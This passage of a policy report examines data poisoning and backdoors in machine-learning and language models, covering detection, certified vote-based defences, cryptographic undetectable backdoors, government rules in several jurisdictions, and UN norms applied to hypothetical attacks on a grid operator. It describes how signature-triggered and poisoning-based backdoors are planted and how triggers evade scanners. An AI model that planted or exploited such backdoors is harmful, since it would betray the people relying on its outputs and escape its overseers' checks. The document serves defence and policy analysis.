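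Detectors can also flag a model that nobody has sabotaged. Reese and colleagues found that models trained without tampering pick up shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that behave much like planted triggers. Detectors flag these shortcuts, and attackers can exploit them. If the ministry does find a backdoor, no known method removes it with certainty while leaving the rest of the model intact, so the safest course is to use another model.

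### Splitting the data and taking a vote

One defence against poisoned training data has a mathematical guarantee. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into k parts, trains a separate model on each, and lets the models vote on every input. A hash of each record's content determines which part it goes into, so adding a record cannot move any of the others. A poisoned record therefore affects only one part and can change at most one vote.

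Suppose the ministry splits its traffic records into 250 parts. For a certain connection, 150 models vote "malicious", 90 vote "benign" and 10 vote "needs review". Each poisoned record can at best turn one "malicious" vote into a "benign" one, which reduces the lead of 60 by two. After 30 such records the vote is 120 to 120, and after 31 it is 119 to 121. With n₁ votes for the winner and n₂ for the runner-up, the answer survives

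⌊ (n₁ − n₂) / 2 ⌋ = ⌊ (150 − 90) / 2 ⌋ = 30

added or deleted records if ties go to "malicious", and 29 if they go to "benign". Altering an existing record counts double, because it takes a record out of one part and may put a new one into another. The ministry can thus withstand 15 altered records without knowing which they are or what the attacker was trying to do.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee extends to backdoors. A connection that carries a trigger is an input like any other, so if the lead is large enough, the vote on it is the same as it would have been after clean training. The guarantee does not cover a trigger that also fools cleanly trained models, because that is ordinary evasion.

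Splitting the training data lowers accuracy. CIFAR-10, a standard test for image classifiers, has 50,000 training pictures, so each of 250 parts contains about 200. Levine and Feizi's individual models then classified 35% of test pictures correctly, and their combined vote classified 56% correctly. For half of the test pictures, the vote was correct and guaranteed to stay the same even if five training examples were poisoned. With 50 parts, accuracy rose to 70% and the guarantee to nine poisoned examples. On the much easier task of reading handwritten digits, 1,200 parts gave 96% accuracy and a guarantee against 448 poisoned examples. A ministry with ten million traffic records could train each of 250 models on 40,000 of them, so the method might suit its detector well.

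*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) refines the scheme by using each record in several models in a controlled way. According to the *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if the best possible learner needs n clean examples to get an answer right, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. Voting already comes within a constant factor of that limit. If the conjecture is true, a much better guarantee would require models that learn from fewer examples.

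The method is impractical for large language models because they need so much text. A model with 500 billion weights would need an estimated 11 trillion training tokens. If that text were split into 250 parts, each part would contain 44 billion tokens, which by the usual rule of 20 tokens per weight is enough for a model of only 2.2 billion weights. Combining the votes of 250 such models would not match the capability of one large model. To make each voter as capable as the original, the developer would need 2,750 trillion tokens of separate text and 250 full training runs, and would then have to run 250 large models to generate each word. Voting also works poorly for writing, because when several words fit a sentence equally well, the winner may lead by only one or two votes.

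With 250 parts, the guarantee can never cover more than 125 documents, so it could not cover the 250-document attack. The defence might well hold in practice, although nobody could prove that it would. If the documents were spread evenly, each part would contain only one, and even 100 in a single training set failed to plant a backdoor.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether a customer could ever rule out a backdoor by inspection. In their setting a dishonest supplier trains a classifier h̃ for a customer and keeps a secret key. With the key, the supplier can change any input x very slightly into an x′ that gets a different answer:

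h̃(x′) ≠ h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish h̃ from an honestly trained classifier h noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size n, such as n². Trying all combinations of n bits is not efficient, because it takes 2ⁿ steps.

If the customer can only query the model, the supplier can hide a backdoor in any classifier. The supplier adds a component that checks whether certain unimportant digits of the input form a valid digital signature for the rest, and flips the answer if they do. A bank that bought such a model to assess loans would reject an applicant as usual, unless the supplier had told the applicant which last digits to put in the requested amount. To find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ, the bank would have to forge a signature.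 A customer who has the weights might notice the component.

Goldwasser and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result for customers who can see the weights and the training data. It covers two simple types of classifier, those based on random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer. Training for both starts with a large table of random numbers. The supplier draws the table from a distribution that looks ordinary but has a secret pattern, then runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Detecting the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. For the Fourier type, this problem is at least as hard as certain questions about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the neural network, it is related to finding a tightly connected group hidden in a random network.

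The theorem applies only to attackers who control the training, or at least its random numbers. It therefore covers dishonest suppliers but not outsiders who plant web pages in the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors made by poisoning data would probably be detectable. The proof for customers with full access to the model does not cover language models. Scanners could still catch careless attackers, who are presumably the majority.

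### Replies to the theorem

A later paper, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), extends the result to many more models by assuming indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that its code reveals almost nothing about how it works. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) reply that this remains far from practical and that even an honest supplier would have to deliver scrambled models.

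They also describe a weakness in the original lattice construction, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn had pointed out to them. Someone without the key can efficiently find manipulated inputs that work even better than the supplier's, so the key gives no real advantage. The key does give an advantage in their own construction, which applies to deep networks that begin by compressing the input with a fixed table of random numbers. The honest and backdoored versions are so close statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart. But this backdoor has a different effect, which is to let the supplier change an input a great deal while hardly changing the model's output.

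*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the guarantee to modern image classifiers, which brings the idea closer to products. In one test on CIFAR-10, the trigger made a model label ships as trucks 93% of the time, compared with 33% for a clean model. Overall accuracy fell from 94% to 91%, which a customer might notice if they had a clean model for comparison.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on backdoors planted through poisoned data. If an attacker's only influence is through the labels of the poisoned examples, the model has to learn the rule for what counts as a trigger from those examples. A defender who has equally many examples, marked as triggering or not, can run the same training and learn the same rule. An attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. But the defender needs examples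 of the trigger, which usually means that the attack has already happened or that testers have found the trigger by chance. The result does not provide a way to discover that a backdoor exists.

It is also possible to neutralise some backdoors without finding them. Goldwasser (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, uses an idea that a simple case makes clear. If the correct answers follow a linear function f, then for any r

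f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

To get an answer for an input x, the user picks a random r and asks the model about x + r and r, but never about x itself. If an attacker has planted a trigger in x, that input never reaches the model, so the trigger does not work. The method requires correct answers to have a mathematical structure that lets the user work out the answer for x from the other two. Nobody knows whether the answers have such a structure in tasks like detecting malicious traffic or writing a good summary.

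### What would overturn the proofs

The results of Goldwasser and colleagues hold only if the underlying problems have no efficient solution. An efficient algorithm for the lattice problems would invalidate the assumption behind the proof for the Fourier type, and one for finding the hidden group would do the same for the neural network. An algorithm that is only faster than today's would not be enough. For example, a running time of 2^√n grows more slowly than 2ⁿ but still faster than any power of n.

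Bogdanov and colleagues point out that lattice problems also underlie post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, and that specialists studied these problems at length while setting its standards. The signature version of the theorem works with any secure signature scheme, so a supplier could replace a broken scheme.

A broken signature scheme would do more damage to ordinary protections, because an attacker could replace a data set or a model and forge a matching signature. The ministry can reduce that risk by signing its records and models with two schemes based on different mathematical problems.

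### Which protection stops which attack

The table covers attacks on the integrity of data and models. Preventing theft of model weights requires access controls, and limiting the damage from hidden instructions on a web page depends mostly on the agent's permissions.

| Protection | Stops or exposes | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of a data set | Changes after hashing, such as swapped images | Bad records that were there before |
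| Signed provenance | Forged origins and missing steps | False or poisoned data from a genuine source |
| Filtering | Crude poison, such as gibberish | Plausible falsehoods and poison with no visible sign |
| Signed model | A file that an intruder has replaced | Look-alikes with their own signature; a supplier's backdoor |
| Safe file format | Programs that run when someone opens the file | Backdoors in the weights |
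| Bill of materials | Known bad components, once someone has reported them | Anything the supplier left out or nobody has reported |
| Hardware attestation | Replaced firmware or software | Intrusions after start-up; a model that was bad on arrival |
| Backdoor scan | Many backdoors with a fixed trigger and response | Triggers based on meaning, unreliable backdoors, cryptographic backdoors |
| Partition and vote | Any poisoning up to the certified number of records | Larger attacks and tampering after training; too costly for large language models |

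## From agency guidance to binding rules

If the foreign ministry hears that somebody poisoned a batch of web pages last spring, it can't find out whether its drafting model was trained on them unless the developer recorded which pages it collected and when. Developers gain little from keeping such records, so governments have begun to ask for them, along with other protections, at first in voluntary guidance. Standards bodies have since turned some of that guidance into requirements that a buyer can put in a contract, and a few governments have written parts of it into law.

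### Advice from security agencies

Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, led the work on the first joint guidelines for secure AI development, published on 27 November 2023. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), 23 agencies from 18 countries endorsed them. They are meant for anyone who provides an AI system, including companies that build on somebody else's model. The NCSC's *UK develops new global guidelines AI security* describes them as the first global guidelines, though neither China nor Russia was among the 18 countries.

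Those guidelines covered the whole life of a system in general terms. *AI Data Security*, which the NSA and its partners published in May 2025, covers the data in much more detail. It deals with three risks: third-party data that arrives already compromised, data that is deliberately altered, and drift. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that use AI every day, such as American federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

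Most of its ten recommended practices, such as encryption, access controls and secure deletion, would suit any sensitive data. A few go further, recommending that developers record changes to the data in a signed ledger that nobody can edit afterwards, and use quantum-resistant signatures. Before a training run, developers should check the certificate of the database that holds the training data, and abort if the check fails. A model's output should have the same classification as its input, so a model's summary of secret cables is also secret.

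The advice on web data is harder to follow. The agencies suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. This would stop an attacker who has bought a few expired domains, but it would do less against the Pravda network, which has about 150 sites. The agencies also advise organisations that cannot properly check web-crawled data not to use it until a better system of trust exists. Few ministries could check a billion pages, so they would have to rely on a developer's claim to have done so.

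For that case the agencies recommend a formal certificate in which the supplier of a data set or model would attest that it is free from known compromised data. A supplier that has never checked for poisoned data could truthfully sign this, because the certificate covers only known problems. The agencies call filtering a "best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical, for now, to prescribe exact methods. They also suggest that suppliers describe their filters and provide test results, which is better because a buyer could then ask what share of deliberately planted documents the filters caught.

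In March 2026, agencies from eight countries, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore, issued a revised guide to AI supply chains. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists the main additions, including quarantining outside data and testing whether models perform as expected. The guide, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, gives a question for each risk that buyers can ask vendors, such as how they know that nobody has tampered with their training data. It recommends keeping external data on isolated machines until it passes automated tests, using file formats that contain only weights, and maintaining a register of approved model versions. Contracts could give the customer audit rights and forbid the vendor to train on the customer's data.

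Parts of this guide are poorly supported. As a case study, the agencies write that joint reporting "confirmed that adversarial actors are already poisoning AI training data". They link to the May 2025 guidance, which uses researchers' experiments to explain how poisoning works and what it costs. That guidance calls poisoning a viable threat but does not confirm that attacks have happened. The agencies also mention research from 2025 in which several organisations had been victims, but give no details. They suggest fine-tuning or pruning a model before use, which they say can reduce some poisoning. In the experiments described earlier, however, backdoors often survived further training, and Hu and colleagues found that fine-tuning made theirs more effective.

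Two other documents followed in May 2026. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, presents what the G7 countries' agencies agreed a list of an AI system's components should contain at a minimum. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, the G7 document describes such a list as "not sufficient" by itself and recommends connecting it to tools that scan for vulnerabilities.

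The other document, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, came from six agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) dates it to 1 May. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. A ministry that followed this advice could not let an agent read its diplomats' mail. Many organisations will presumably ignore the advice, since agents are much less useful without access to mail and files.

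### A British code becomes a European standard

The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. The code sets out 13 principles, divided into numbered provisions. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, but the code is voluntary, so even the requirements apply only to organisations that choose to follow it. In the consultation beforehand, 80% of respondents endorsed the government's plan.

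The code states that developers will probably discover poisoned data from public sources only after training, "if at all", so it requires them to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it. It also recommends recording at least the address of each scraped page and the date and time of the download, so that developers can tell whether a reported attack affected their data.

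The ministry in the opening example would need this detail, yet recording it is only recommended. Requiring it would cost developers little. An address and a time take up perhaps 100 bytes, so records for a billion pages would fit into 100 gigabytes, less than an ordinary laptop can store. With these records, a developer could search for pages from a domain that had changed hands and tell customers within hours which models had trained on those pages.

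For models, the code requires developers to release hashes of the components they share, to protect confidential weights in proportion to the risk, and to test the security of everything they release. An organisation that adopts a poorly documented model must be able to justify the choice in writing. If it plans to use a released model, it must rerun the evaluations itself rather than rely on the developer's results. The code recommends independent testers but does not require them.

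According to the UK government, the code is unlikely to cover organisations that offer or sell models without developing or deploying them, but other British codes are likely to. Model-sharing platforms could be among these organisations, even though researchers found dozens of malicious files on such platforms.

After the consultation, the UK government added a principle on the end of a system's life, which covers transferring and deleting training data and models. The government wanted more than a national code, so it then took the text to ETSI, a European standards organisation with members in more than 60 countries. ETSI published a technical specification in April 2025, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models* (2025), and later a full European standard, EN 304 223. ETSI (2026) announced the standard on 14 January, with the same number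 of principles as the code. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard to both the British code and the multinational guidelines of 2023.

A European standard can have legal effect without being a law. If the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal in support of a particular law, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The Estonian catalogue entry for ETSI EN 304 223 lists "None" under directives or regulations, so following that standard is good evidence of care but does not create this presumption.

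Customers can still push suppliers to follow the standard. Under the British code, an organisation that hires an outside provider must investigate that provider and should make sure it follows the code too. If a few large buyers did this, their suppliers would have to comply to keep the contracts, and would pass the demand on to their own suppliers.

### NIST's route from advice to duty

Most NIST documents bind nobody outside government, but its taxonomy of attacks is influential because others use its vocabulary. The March 2026 guide gives the matching NIST codes for attacks on data and on models, so that vendors and customers in different countries can tell whether they mean the same attack. It notes that low-quality or biased data has no code because this is "not an intentional attack".

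On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new taxonomy that focuses on attacks on agents, with comments due by 18 December. The draft calls AI "Super Intelligence". NIST explains on its website that federal departments must now use that term, though older documents keep the old one.

NIST is also adapting its general security documents to AI. Its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, adds considerations for AI to the outcomes in its Cybersecurity Framework. That framework is voluntary, as Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* points out. The draft's three focus areas are securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first concerns AI as a target. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, in *Workshop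 Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, summarise a January 2026 discussion that was to inform the next draft.

NIST's control overlays may have more force. US federal agencies have to select protections for their information systems from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, and an overlay adapts that selection to a particular kind of technology. In January 2026 NIST released an annotated outline of an overlay for using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which would include models that screen network traffic. Once an agency adopts such an overlay for a system, protecting the training data becomes part of the security review the system has to pass.

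### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them resilient against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change how the systems behave. Under Article 15, providers must also take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data (data poisoning), attacks on pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning), inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

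The phrase "where appropriate" gives the provider considerable discretion. The act does not specify how many poisoned documents a system must withstand, and given the research so far, nobody could set a sensible number for language models. The provider has to explain its choices in technical documentation, which covers where the training data came from, how the provider selected and cleaned it, and what security measures protect the system. This documentation provides some of the records that the British code recommends.

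For most high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own compliance. Authorities can demand the documentation afterwards and, under certain conditions, examine the training data. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fines give providers a strong reason to keep good records, but an outside inspector would probably investigate only after something had gone wrong.

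None of these duties applies yet. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts the voluntary G7 list of components with the act's parallel obligations, which will bind companies once they take effect. The duties were due to start in August 2026 for systems considered high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or the operation of critical infrastructure, but a 2026 amendment moved that date to December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, the new date is August 2028. The Commission had argued for a delay partly because the technical standards companies need were not ready.

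Even then, Article 15 would probably not cover either of the foreign ministry's models. Drafting reports is not on the list of high-risk uses. The traffic detector probably does not count as a safety component of critical infrastructure, because the act's preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. The act also does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security. Models like this detector were the clearest case of what concerned states in 2024, when they recorded their concern about AI "as used in the context of ICT security", but the EU's strictest rule on poisoning does not cover most of them.

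Since August 2025, another part of the act has required developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on. The act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This duty is aimed more at leaks and theft of the weights than at poisoned data. Developers of general-purpose models must also publish a summary of their training content. The Commission's template for the summary includes a list of the largest web domains they scraped, so an obscure domain hosting an attacker's 250 pages would not appear on it.

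### American defence contracts

The United States has no general law like Article 15. Congress has instead acted through government purchasing. In the defence authorisation act for 2026, passed in December 2025, it told the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must address supply chain risks, including data poisoning, as well as tampering with AI systems and the theft of systems or data. It must build on existing security rules for contractors, and the department must write the requirements into its contracts.

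A contractor therefore has no duty under this part of the act until a requirement appears in the procurement rules or in its own contract. That requirement could be stricter than Article 15, because the customer can specify the tests, inspect the results and refuse to pay, but it applies more narrowly. A hospital that buys the same model benefits only if the developer makes one secure version for everybody, which may well be cheaper than making two.

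Congress also told the department to adopt a policy against threats specific to AI, such as altered models and harmful code in model files. Other parts of the American government still often respond to threats with advisories. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the advisory on distillation.

### What China checks in training data

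China regulated training data before the EU or the United States. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. Providers must use data from lawful sources, and their models' output must uphold "core socialist values". A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities.

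In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document on how to assess training data. Before collecting from a source, a provider checks a sample and must not use the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. Human reviewers later read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole collection, and at least 96% must pass. Providers must also be able to trace where their data came from. A national standard on generative AI services, in effect since November 2025, builds on this document, and companion standards cover training data and its labelling. The standards are formally recommendations, but a provider that wants to pass the assessment has good reason to follow them.

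The document lists 31 risks that the data must not contain, including incitement to overthrow the state, damage to the country's image, discrimination, and violations of privacy or copyright. Most concern a text's content, so a page that an independent historian published in good faith can contain one of these risks even though no attack has taken place.

Such a check is almost useless against a small backdoor. If 250 poisoned documents sit among a billion clean ones, the expected number in a random sample of 4,000 is

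4,000 × 250 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.001

An inspector would find one in about a thousand such samples, and would then have to recognise it. Recognising it would change little, because a collection passes with up to 160 bad items in the sample. The limits make sense for a regulator who worries about what a model has mostly read, but an attacker needs far less bad data than they allow.

In August 2025 China's Ministry of State Security warned the public about poisoning in the narrower sense, saying that harmful output rises by 11.2% if 0.01% of the training text is false. The effect depends heavily on what the attacker plants, so no single figure can hold for all models and all falsehoods, but the ministry was right that small amounts can matter. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is the first version to include an article on AI. The article commits the state to support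 AI research and training data and to strengthen the monitoring of risks, but it contains no instructions for developers on handling a poisoned data set.

### Russian state systems

Russia's main rule on this subject is Order No. 117 of the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC), which took effect in March 2026 and regulates the protection of information in the information systems of state bodies and institutions. If such a system uses AI, its operator must protect the data sets, the models and their parameters against unauthorised access and interference. The operator may not pass restricted information to the model's developer, even to improve the model. The operator must also limit what users may ask and detect unreliable answers.

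State information systems need a formal certificate before they go into operation, so someone other than the developer checks compliance with this rule. The check covers the whole system, and an examiner who certifies servers and access rights may have no way to find a backdoor in the weights. FSTEC's public threat database has listed training data poisoning, training data theft and model substitution for several years. Of the laws described here, the Russian order would most clearly cover a foreign ministry's own models.

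### Who has to comply, and who checks

| | Who has to follow it | Demands for data | Demands for models | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational guidelines, November 2023 | Nobody; advice to providers | Document and protect it | Protect against theft and tampering | None |
| *AI Data Security*, May 2025 | Nobody; advice mainly to American agencies, contractors and infrastructure | Hashes, signed ledger, filtering | Assurances about training data | Supplier's certificate |
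| Supply-chain guide, March 2026 | Nobody; advice to developers and users | Quarantine and tests | Safe formats, register of approved versions | User's own tests, audits under contract |
| British code, January 2025, and ETSI standard | Those who adopt it or agree to it in a contract | Records of public sources | Hashes, security tests | Own assessment or the customer's |
| EU AI Act, Article 15, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems | Measures against poisoning, where appropriate | Measures against poisoned components | Mostly self-assessment; fines |
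| US defence act, December 2025 | Defense Department, then its contractors | Address poisoning in the supply chain | Address tampering and theft | Contract terms |
| Chinese rules and standards, from August 2023 | Services for the public in China | Lawful, traceable sources; limits on forbidden content | Tests of the model's answers | Security assessment and registration |
| Russian Order No. 117, March 2026 | State bodies and institutions | Protect data sets; keep restricted data from the developer | Protect models and parameters | Certificate for the system |

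The stricter checks in the table mostly cover things an inspector can see: a document, a model's answer on a forbidden subject, or a server's settings. No government requires proof that a model contains no backdoor, and none could, since no test can provide that proof for a large model.

### What each government counts as a threat

All these governments would agree that a stranger who secretly alters a ministry's training logs is attacking it. They differ over openly published text. China treats a truthful article about a banned movement as a defect in the data, and its removal as a security measure. The agencies that issued the March 2026 guide treat the same article as ordinary training text, and might count the absence of such articles as bias.

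The contrast is only partial. In *AI Data Security*, the NSA and its partners treat disinformation in training data as a form of poisoning and advise developers to remove it. In a passage on statistical bias, they also cite an American executive order that requires government AI to be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In a government system, an official will have to decide which texts are false or ideological. Still, the American order concerns AI that the government develops, whereas the Chinese rules apply to every chatbot on sale to the public.

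When security rules also cover political content, complying with them may make a model less safe for its users. CrowdStrike's researchers found that DeepSeek's model wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned Tibet or the Uyghurs, and they thought the company's efforts to comply with Chinese content rules might explain this.

Governments also differ over whom they suspect. The Russian ban on sending restricted data to a model's developer guards against possible spying by the supplier. Article 15 concerns "unauthorised third parties", such as an intruder or someone who poisons web pages, but not a provider who plants a backdoor in its own product. Governments can therefore all support a call to secure training data while having different dangers in mind.

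### Whether AI needs rules of its own

In their 2026 guidance on AI agents, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other agencies oppose treating AI security as a separate discipline. They argue that AI systems "are fundamentally IT systems", which run on the same machines and networks as other IT systems and face many of the same threats. Organisations already know how to restrict access, monitor systems and respond to incidents. A second set of procedures would cost money and could leave gaps where each team expects the other to act.

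The American agency CISA had already taken a similar position in 2023, saying that AI models and their data belong in ordinary software bills of materials "since AI is software", as quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). When the G7 list came out, CISA repeated that AI systems are still software systems, according to TechInformed's *CISA, G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements*.

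The UK government takes the opposite view and justified its code by citing the "distinct differences" between AI and software. It named data poisoning, indirect prompt injection, the difficulty of seeing inside a model, and the way AI projects manage data. ETSI likewise calls AI a distinct challenge for cybersecurity.

Ordinary security measures would have dealt with many of the attacks described so far. A malware scanner or a safe file format would have stopped the fake Qwen2 model that opened a connection to an attacker, and a list of components would have revealed the tampered LiteLLM library. Eclypsium's changes to weights in memory required control of the host machine or its firmware, which administrators already try to prevent. Nearly all the malicious model files that researchers have documented on sharing platforms were conventional programs packaged in a model file. An organisation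 with a small budget should therefore probably spend most of it on ordinary measures.

Poisoned web pages can put a backdoor in a model even when every ordinary security control works. A developer with fully patched servers, strong passwords and no intrusions could still collect 250 planted documents from public sites and train on them. An auditor with a general checklist would have no reason to ask where the documents came from. The provision on recording the source and date of each page addresses this problem, and would be out of place in a code for ordinary software.

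Prompt injection is a flaw in language models, but the best-known way to limit the damage, giving a program only the access it needs, is decades old. A rule specific to AI is still useful because developers might otherwise wrongly assume that the problem can be fixed completely.

In practice the two camps are closer than their statements suggest. Britain's NCSC helped to write the 2026 guidance against treating AI security as a separate discipline, while the British government promoted a separate code for it. That code describes AI security as a subset of cybersecurity and is meant to be read as an addendum to a code for software. NIST's profile and overlays also supplement general documents. In the EU, a high-risk AI system that meets the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on digital products, can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act.

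A sensible addition to ordinary rules would be fairly short, covering records of where training data came from, hashes of models, new tests after each retraining, and limits on what an AI agent may do. An inspector can check all of these. A long, detailed AI law would become outdated, since the agencies themselves cannot yet say how to filter a web crawl, and the standards for Article 15 were late even though the law describes the attacks in only one sentence.

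A dishonest supplier can get around both kinds of rule: it can sign its model, publish the hashes, keep perfect records and still deliver a backdoor that no scanner finds. Governments that fear this have turned to bans. In the same defence act, Congress ordered the Defense Department to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. A ban based on origin requires no testing or cooperation from the supplier, but it also excludes products without backdoors from the same source and does not protect against an American replacement trained on poisoned web pages.

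## What the norms of state behaviour say about poisoned data and altered models

A ban on a foreign model protects only the government that imposes it. The UN's eleven norms of responsible state behaviour are the nearest thing to an agreed standard for what governments expect of one another. Experts from twenty governments drew them up in 2015, and the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by them. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026), a study for the disarmament institute UNIDIR, records that Cuba and Iran still doubt the norms' legitimacy because too few countries took part in drafting them. In 2021 another group of experts added an agreed commentary on each norm.

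The norms are older than ChatGPT. When states restated several of them in the norms chapter of the United Nations' *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025), they did not mention AI models or training data. Except where states or their experts have taken a position, this section therefore infers from the norms' wording how they apply to the three cases below, and any government could dispute those inferences.

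- **Grid:** A state's intelligence service gets a backdoor into the model that another country's grid operator uses to forecast demand. When the trigger appears, the forecast is far too low and the operator starts too few power stations.
- **Domains:** A state buys lapsed web domains listed in a public image data set and serves altered pictures from them.
- **Propaganda:** A state publishes masses of slanted or false articles, much like those of the Pravda network, and developers' crawlers collect them.

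| Norm | Grid | Domains | Propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| (i) Supply chains and hidden functions | Applies | Probably applies | Does not apply |
| (j) Reporting vulnerabilities | Applies once someone finds the backdoor | Applies once someone finds the pictures | Does not apply |
| (f) No damage to critical infrastructure | Applies once the backdoor does harm, if the act is unlawful | Applies only to intended, unlawful harm to infrastructure | Hardly ever applies |
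| (g) Protecting one's own infrastructure | Applies to the victim | Applies to operators who use the data | Hardly ever applies |
| (c) Use of a state's territory | Applies to a third state that knows of an unlawful act | Doubtful, because the act may be lawful | Very doubtful |

### Norm (i): is a data set an "ICT product"?

Under norm (i), states should take reasonable steps to protect "the integrity of the supply chain" and seek to prevent "the use of harmful hidden functions". In the 2021 United Nations commentary, the experts added "including backdoors". They presumably had ordinary software and hardware in mind, but a backdoor that comes from training is just as hidden and harmful, so the norm fits the grid case.

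The wording is soft, because states promised to "seek to prevent" the use of hidden functions, whereas other norms state what a government should not do. A government that plants a backdoor is obviously not seeking to prevent one, but a plain prohibition would leave less room for dispute. China proposed such a prohibition for companies in 2021, under which suppliers would not install backdoors to take users' data illegally or manipulate their systems. Iran proposed that states should not abuse supply chains under their control to create vulnerabilities. Kastelic lists both among the proposals that failed to win consensus.

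The domains case is harder to fit under norm (i), which is meant to ensure that users can trust "ICT products", a term the experts did not define in their commentary. A list of picture addresses that volunteers compiled and gave away is not much like a product. Most of the measures the experts recommended, such as security requirements for vendors and independent certification, assume a seller. The data set also contains no hidden function, because one appears only when a developer trains a model on the altered pictures.

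But the norm protects the supply chain as well as the finished product. If a trained model is an ICT product, the pictures used to train it are part of its supply chain, whether or not they are products themselves. This seems the better reading, and it fits the final report's call for security throughout a product's life.

Propaganda is different because nobody has tampered with anything. The articles are public, and the developer chose to collect them. If the same sites repeated a phrase that trained models to give a secret response, norm (i) would apply for the same reason as in the domains case.

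### Norm (j): reporting a flaw that has no patch

States agreed in norm (j) to encourage "responsible reporting of ICT vulnerabilities" and to share information about remedies. With ordinary software, a researcher tells the vendor privately, the vendor writes a patch, and both then publish. The experts recommended policies to make this routine and legal protection for the researchers.

If the grid operator's engineers find the backdoor, they would do better to report it to their national incident response team than to the vendor, which may have planted it or may answer to the government that did. The team could warn other countries that use the model. Publishing the trigger would help users test their copies, but it would also let criminals attack any copy still in use, and nobody can recall published weights. Before publishing it, the team could send the trigger privately to known users,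 though it will not know them all.

Poisoned pictures are easier to report because the finder can publish the affected web addresses, and developers can then remove those pictures and retrain. But developers who kept no record of what they downloaded will not know whether they need to do this.

### Norms (f) and (g): the grid before and after the blackout

Most people would apply norm (f) to the grid case. Under it, a state should not conduct or knowingly support activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or impairs its services to the public. The experts gave power generation as an example of critical infrastructure and left each state free to designate more.

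A backdoor can sit in a forecasting model for years without changing its forecasts. Until someone uses the trigger, the backdoor damages and impairs nothing, and norm (f) does not mention preparation. A government that discovers the backdoor before it is used would surely prefer to accuse the other state of attacking its power supply, but it would have to rely on norm (i) instead.

In the domains case, a state that poisons a public image collection may not know that a railway will use it to train a model for spotting obstacles. If trains stop as a result, the state has harmed critical infrastructure, but probably not "intentionally".

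Under norm (g), the country under attack should take "appropriate measures" to protect its own infrastructure. For the grid operator, these might include checking the model's hash, testing each new version, and having engineers who can overrule a forecast. If the operator did none of this, its government would find it hard to show that it had followed norm (g), though that would not excuse the attacker. Under norm (h), states should respond to appropriate requests for help from a country whose infrastructure is under attack. A country with experience of backdoor scanners, for example, could help by examining the model.

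### Norm (c): the third country

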